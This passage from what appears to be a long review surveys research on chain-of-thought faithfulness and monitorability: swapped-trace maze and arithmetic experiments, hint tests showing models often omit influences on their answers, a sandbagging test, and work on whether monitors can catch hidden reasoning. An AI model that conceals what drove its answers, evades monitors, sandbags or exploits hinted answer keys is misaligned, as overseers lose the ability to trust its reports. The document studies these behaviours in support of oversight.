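A network trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes without search steps solved 10.0% of new ones. A network trained with correct search steps solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with fully valid search steps. The researchers then shuffled the search steps among the training mazes, so that each maze was paired with the steps for a different one. Networks trained on this data never wrote fully valid search steps but solved 83.3% of new mazes. On mazes with randomly placed walls, networks trained with shuffled steps solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct steps.

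In a smaller experiment, mixing swapped traces with correct ones lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. Swapped traces might also work partly like filler tokens, but the researchers didn't examine the hidden states.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths didn't reliably make the traces more valid. In the network trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

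The length of a trace was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty, except on the kind of maze the network was trained on. The researchers measured difficulty by how many steps A* needs. For the network trained on loop-free mazes, the rank correlation between length and difficulty was 0.98 on loop-free mazes and 0.02 on mazes with random walls. Across all types of maze, the correlation was 0.008. On grids with no walls, the network solved only 5 of 100 and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

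### The same test in school mathematics

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues repeated the test in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026) and found swapped traces much less useful. They trained networks with 124 million parameters on generated word problems that take up to 15 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around and every answer lies between 0 and 22. A program checks whether each step uses the right quantities.

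| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on swapped traces worked far better than training without traces in the mazes, but slightly worse on word problems of up to 15 operations. Networks trained on swapped traces solved nearly every word problem with up to four operations, but with 20 or more they did about as well as always answering 0, which is right about 15% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder word problems need more steps in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size. This agrees with the limits on serial depth, since twelve layers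 may be enough for a few operations but not for twenty.

The scrambled traces from the right problem were unreadable, but they helped the network much more than readable traces from the wrong problem. The network can therefore use relevant names and numbers without a derivation that a person could follow.

Even the network trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid trace. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. Nearly half of the invalid traces at 23 operations didn't follow the required format. Most of the rest used a wrong quantity that didn't change the answer, because it had the same value as the right one or because the result was later multiplied by zero. Such coincidences are more likely here than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values.

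### From small networks to large models

These networks were trained only on mazes or one kind of word problem, and for some of them all the training traces were swapped. A large pretrained model already associates "9 × 2 =" with 18, and reinforcement learning favours steps that help it reach right answers. The experiments therefore show that training on traces can improve answers even if the traces are not derivations, but not how often this happens in large models.

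Some evidence comes from settings closer to ordinary use. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on their maze data and describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small networks. But fine-tuning on a single format may teach a model habits it wouldn't show elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) used GSM8K solutions instead, inserting six kinds of error into 6,913 of them and carrying each error through the later steps. It reports that reinforcement learning restores reasoning after training on these solutions, which implies that the wrong steps had impaired it somewhat.

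Puduppully and colleagues didn't test swapped traces on pretrained models. The notable loss of performance they mention in such models comes from other studies, where accuracy fell on longer or more complicated problems even though nobody had altered the traces.

The patching experiments described earlier give more direct evidence about pretrained models, but they used short arithmetic problems. Nobody has traced a chain of thousands of tokens in the same detail.

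## Whether the written steps disclose what influenced the answer

A model's answer can depend on its chain of thought even when the chain leaves out what influenced the reasoning. In the egg problem, the model never mentions the friend's answer of 20, so a reader who sees only the chain would take the error for an arithmetic mistake.

### The hint test

To test whether the written steps disclose what influenced an answer, researchers need to know what the influence was, and the simplest way is to add it themselves. They ask a question with and without a clue, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B, where B is wrong. If the model switches to B when given the clue, the clue probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written steps mention it.

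Suppose a model answers 500 questions with four options each. The counts are invented.

| Effect of adding the clue | Questions | Chains that mention the clue |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 350 | not counted |
| The answer changes to the option in the clue | 120 | 48 |
| The answer changes to some other option | 30 | not counted |

The disclosure rate is 48 / 120 = 40%. But the 30 changes in the last row suggest that the model sometimes switches for reasons unrelated to the clue. If such switches are equally likely to land on any of the three remaining options, about 15 of the 120 were also unrelated to the clue. Those 15 chains had no influence from the clue to disclose, so the rate among the others could be 48 / 105, or 46%.

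When a clue has little effect, chance explains a larger share of the answers that match it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample each question many times with and without the clue. If a model gives the clued answer 10% of the time without the clue and 30% with it, the clue accounts for only (0.30 - 0.10) / 0.30, or two thirds, of the clued answers in the second case. A model that disclosed the clue every time it influenced the answer would score only 67%.

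This problem had misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging (answering badly on purpose). Late in a reinforcement learning run, the model's reasoning seemed to become less revealing. Guan and colleagues looked at the samples and found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the hint suggested, so they were probably ordinary mistakes. The researchers then used 60% of each question's samples to decide whether the hint had a real effect, and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 of the run, too few questions showed a real effect to give a reliable result.

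### Results from 2023 to 2025

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or solved examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features changed the models' answers but rarely appeared in the explanations. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the result as evidence against a simple picture in which the question determines the chain and the chain alone determines the answer. Prompts that differed only in the biasing feature led to different answers, even though no chain mentioned it.

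*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning-trained models by putting six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

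### Twelve open-weight models

Young extended the test in March 2026 to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 300 questions from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint, which rearranged the options so that the wrong one came first, rarely changed an answer. The other five, stated in words, led models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times.

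Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table breaks the results down by hint and includes results from a second method of judging the same chains.

| What the prompt states | Disclosed, Claude as judge | Disclosed, keyword search and three other models |
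|---|---|---|
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question list B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key showed B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Model size explained very little of the variation in disclosure. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, differed by almost 25 percentage points. Models with longer chains did not consistently disclose more.

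Two models can have very different disclosure rates and still be influenced without disclosing it about equally often. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3% of the hints that influenced it and Seed-1.6-Flash only 39.7%, but Qwen followed hints in 44.6% of runs and Seed in 22.4%. Multiplying each model's follow rate by the share of hints it didn't disclose gives an undisclosed influence in roughly 14% of runs for both.

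Whether a hint is helpful also seems to affect whether the model discloses it. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones in a study of 445 logic puzzles. A helpful hint may only confirm what the model works out anyway, which would leave less reason to mention it.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two columns of rates in the table differ by as much as 43 points because the methods use different criteria. The keyword search accepts any chain with a phrase such as "the professor believes", and three language models judge the remaining chains by majority vote. Claude judged every chain on whether the answer depended on the hint. Suppose a model mentions the professor's view, writes that it will check independently, and then reaches B through a faulty calculation. The keyword search would count this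 as disclosure, but a stricter judge might not, because the model gives the calculation as its reason.

Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares these methods. For the professor hint, the keyword method passed 883 chains that Claude failed, while Claude passed only 2 that the keyword method failed. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these chains. They would have agreed on about 54% if each had assigned its labels at random but in the same proportions.

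The choice of method also changes which models look most open. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keyword method and seventh with Claude as the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 94.8% with one method and 74.8% with the other, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, and the model may have changed since, so the choice of method accounts for only part of that difference.

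Neither method is a reliable reference. The three models on the panel received at most 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens) of each chain, but half of the chains from OLMo-3-7B-Think were longer than 3,800 tokens, so the panel could easily miss an acknowledgement that came late. Comparing rates from different studies therefore can't establish whether one model discloses more than another, or whether disclosure has improved over time.

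Another objection, made in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that a chain which leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything a large network computes. On questions that combine several facts, many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. The models also mentioned hints much more often when given more computation. The argument is sound as a point about definition, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the professor's opinion decided the answer.

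### Thinking text and visible answers

Many interfaces show only the final response, so users may never see an influence that is mentioned only in the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the final response separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
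|---|---|
| In the thinking text only | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The models varied widely. With gpt-oss-120b, 93.0% of the thinking texts contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did. With Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

Young's abstract for *Lie to Me* suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement in their answers. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The models were instructed to select exactly one answer, and a model that replies with little more than a letter omits everything else along with the acknowledgement. The word lists also included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning, so some matches in the long thinking texts probably had nothing to do with the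 hint. Whatever the cause, anyone checking for outside influence learns much more from the thinking text than from the answer.

### Clues that take work to use

The main reply to the hint tests is that chains can leave things out and still be useful for detecting complex behaviour. A model can use a hint that names the answer without writing anything down, but it has to work through a clue in writing if this takes more steps than one forward pass allows. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes and tests this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It expects that much of the dangerous reasoning worth detecting, such as planning sabotage, is complex enough to benefit from written steps.

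METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and used 131 different clues to those answers. It used only problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried them, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. One clue, a note in a software project, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin sentence. The sentence has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

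For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the indicated answer without a chain of thought. It called a clue trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and said a clue required a chain if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The three clues METR took from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model. When the clue required a chain, METR found only three chains out of 21,272 that plausibly neither showed the steps for working out the clue nor mentioned using it.

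This is consistent with the low rates Chen and colleagues found, because METR used a more lenient definition. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In one of METR's illustrative chains, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this chain as faithful in the relaxed sense because it shows every step, even though it gives a false source. It fails the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. By that definition, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

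METR also tested whether the chains were informative enough to reveal when a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the prompt with the clue. o3 flagged 99.3% of the chains where the model had used a clue and 3.8% of those where it hadn't. Detection was about as good for trivial clues, even though the chains often didn't mention them. Detection may have been easy, since a correct answer to a very hard problem without a proper derivation is suspicious in itself.

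Such a detector is less useful when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 100,000 chains used a clue, a detector with these rates would correctly flag about 99 chains and wrongly flag about 3,800, so only one flagged chain in 39 would be a real case. The models METR tested also usually ignored the clues, often more than 85% of the time, until METR wrote a prompt that made them use the clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt could have made the models mention the clues unusually often.

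Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Google's Gemini models in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguished chains that justify an answer the model already has from chains that perform a necessary computation. When a hint named a wrong answer, the models often followed it, and their written steps often left it out. When the models had to compute the suggested answer, they followed the hint only slightly more often than chance, and often mentioned it when they did.

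### Whether the reply holds for newer models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated this test with eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 60 GPQA questions per model that it could usually or at least sometimes answer correctly, because a model that doesn't know the answer has more reason to accept a hint. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this restriction roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints. The main measure was

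excess = share of answers that follow the hint without disclosing it - share that match it when there is no hint

For simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b to 38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero in most models and to 5 points in GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B still had an excess of 17 points, but on a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints and almost always disclosed doing so.

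The result supports the reply, but the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for why a model may ignore a complex hint. The model may be unable to work out the hint without writing down the steps, or it may become less willing to use a hint once it reasons about it openly. Only the first explanation means that the computation forces disclosure.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needs a chain to solve different kinds of clue, by subtracting its accuracy without a chain from its accuracy with one. Most models needed the chain for clues that required multiplying long numbers. GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56 points from it, but Opus 4.8 gained at most 12. Most models could solve the clues based on logical constraints without one, but gpt-oss-120b needed a chain for the harder ones. Whether a task requires written steps may therefore depend on the model.

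The main weakness of the reply is that it applies only to reasoning a model can't do without writing, and, as an earlier section described, models can do more without writing as they improve. A later model can use a clue without writing even if that clue required written work in 2025. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI expect chains to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Besides growing ability without a chain, they point to a model's control over what its chain contains, which they found can increase with reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. They describe both measures as imperfect proxies. draganover calls on all leading developers to publish how ability without a chain changes with perplexity.

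*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that warned that the ability to monitor chains may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

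Models also tend to disclose clues that they could have worked out without a chain. In every combination of model and clue that Dhoot and colleagues tested, the model used the clue without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. The researchers suspect that training has made writing out such steps a habit. If so, models could continue to disclose clues after they no longer need a chain to use them, but further training could also weaken the habit. The results therefore support monitoring current models more strongly than relying on monitoring in future ones.

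### Longer chains and larger models

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) studied the effects of length and size with 13 tests in 24 settings. It measured monitorability, or how well an observer, usually another model, can predict something about a model's behaviour. For example, the observer may have to decide from the chain whether the model relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. The basic score is the share of real cases the observer catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. By this formula, METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962 ≈ 0.96, while an observer that flagged everything would score 0.

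Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The chain is incomplete, but an observer who knows that 2 × 2 is 4 can still follow it. Conversely, a chain might contain all the relevant information in a form the observer can't read.

In OpenAI's tests, models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and in almost every setting observers who read the chain did much better than those who saw only actions and answers. Chen and colleagues found that chains which omitted the hint were longer, but this may not conflict with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI compared levels of effort and Chen and colleagues compared chains written under the same conditions. A model may need extra text to justify an answer it took from a hint, even if more reasoning generally reveals more.

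To test the effect of size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about 100, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could nearly match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. This fits the idea that a larger network can do more reasoning per token without writing it down. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a "monitorability tax". But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the relationship between size and monitorability is uncertain.

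Follow-up questions can also reveal more. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a question such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully. Reading the chain of thought from this follow-up improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning had been short. Reading only the follow-up answer helped less, which is consistent with Young's comparison of thinking text and answers.

### How training changes disclosure

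Reinforcement learning based only on final answers doesn't directly reward a model for mentioning a hint. It can affect disclosure indirectly by making the model rely more on its chain of thought or by teaching it to exploit hints. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that such early gains depend strongly on the training data and don't occur in every model. Young reports that Chen and colleagues saw modest gains in disclosure that soon levelled off. When training taught models to use hints to earn rewards, the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

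OLMo-3's developers published the weights from each stage of training, so researchers can see how disclosure changes between stages. Dhoot and colleagues gave four versions the same 100 questions with simple hints, 20 times each.

| Stage | How often the model follows the hint | Disclosure when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written chains | Most often | Highest |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | Less often | Lower |
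| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Least often of the three | No clear recovery |

After the imitation stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After the preference stage, it more often wrote an argument leading to the suggested answer and presented it as its own. The last stage made the model less likely to follow hints but no more likely to disclose them. These results come from one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

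Training pressure on the text of the chain can make it less informative, as Google found in a small run (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026).

Researchers have also tried to reward informative chains. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses the conditional mutual information between the chain Z and the output O, given the question X:

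I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) - H(O | X, Z)

The information a chain provides about the answer is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty, H. If a model answers A or B equally often and its chain always settles which, the chain provides one bit. Training to increase this information preserved monitorability as effectively as a method that relied on knowing which outputs had the property the observer was looking for. The paper also shows that informative chains aren't always monitorable. For example, a chain that consists only of "so the answer is B" settles the output completely but gives no hint of the reason.

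*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) concentrates the training on the least informative chains because an observer is most likely to miss misbehaviour there. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) deals with rewards that favour something the developers didn't intend. Its method compares outputs that earned different rewards for the same question, has a language model describe what the reward seems to favour, and uses that description in further training. The developers therefore don't need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

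Rewarding faithfulness directly has been less successful. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for depending on the chain of thought did no better than a reward for accuracy alone, and neither improved on the original model. The dependence reward measured how much the model's behaviour changed when the researchers disturbed its reasoning, so a model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever that text contained. Repeated runs with the same reward also differed more than runs with different rewards, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that a reward works.

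Rewards for faithfulness and correctness can also interfere with each other. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) could improve either one alone, but correctness stopped improving when it added the two rewards. In one comparison, a general measure of faithfulness rose slightly while the share of chains that credited the hint fell below its starting value. Training for causal dependence therefore doesn't guarantee that the written steps will disclose what influenced the answer.

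Another approach is to stop the hint from changing the answer, which would leave nothing to disclose. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to give equivalent answers to prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion. It cites several methods that do this, but also a study in which such training made models more likely to agree with the user.
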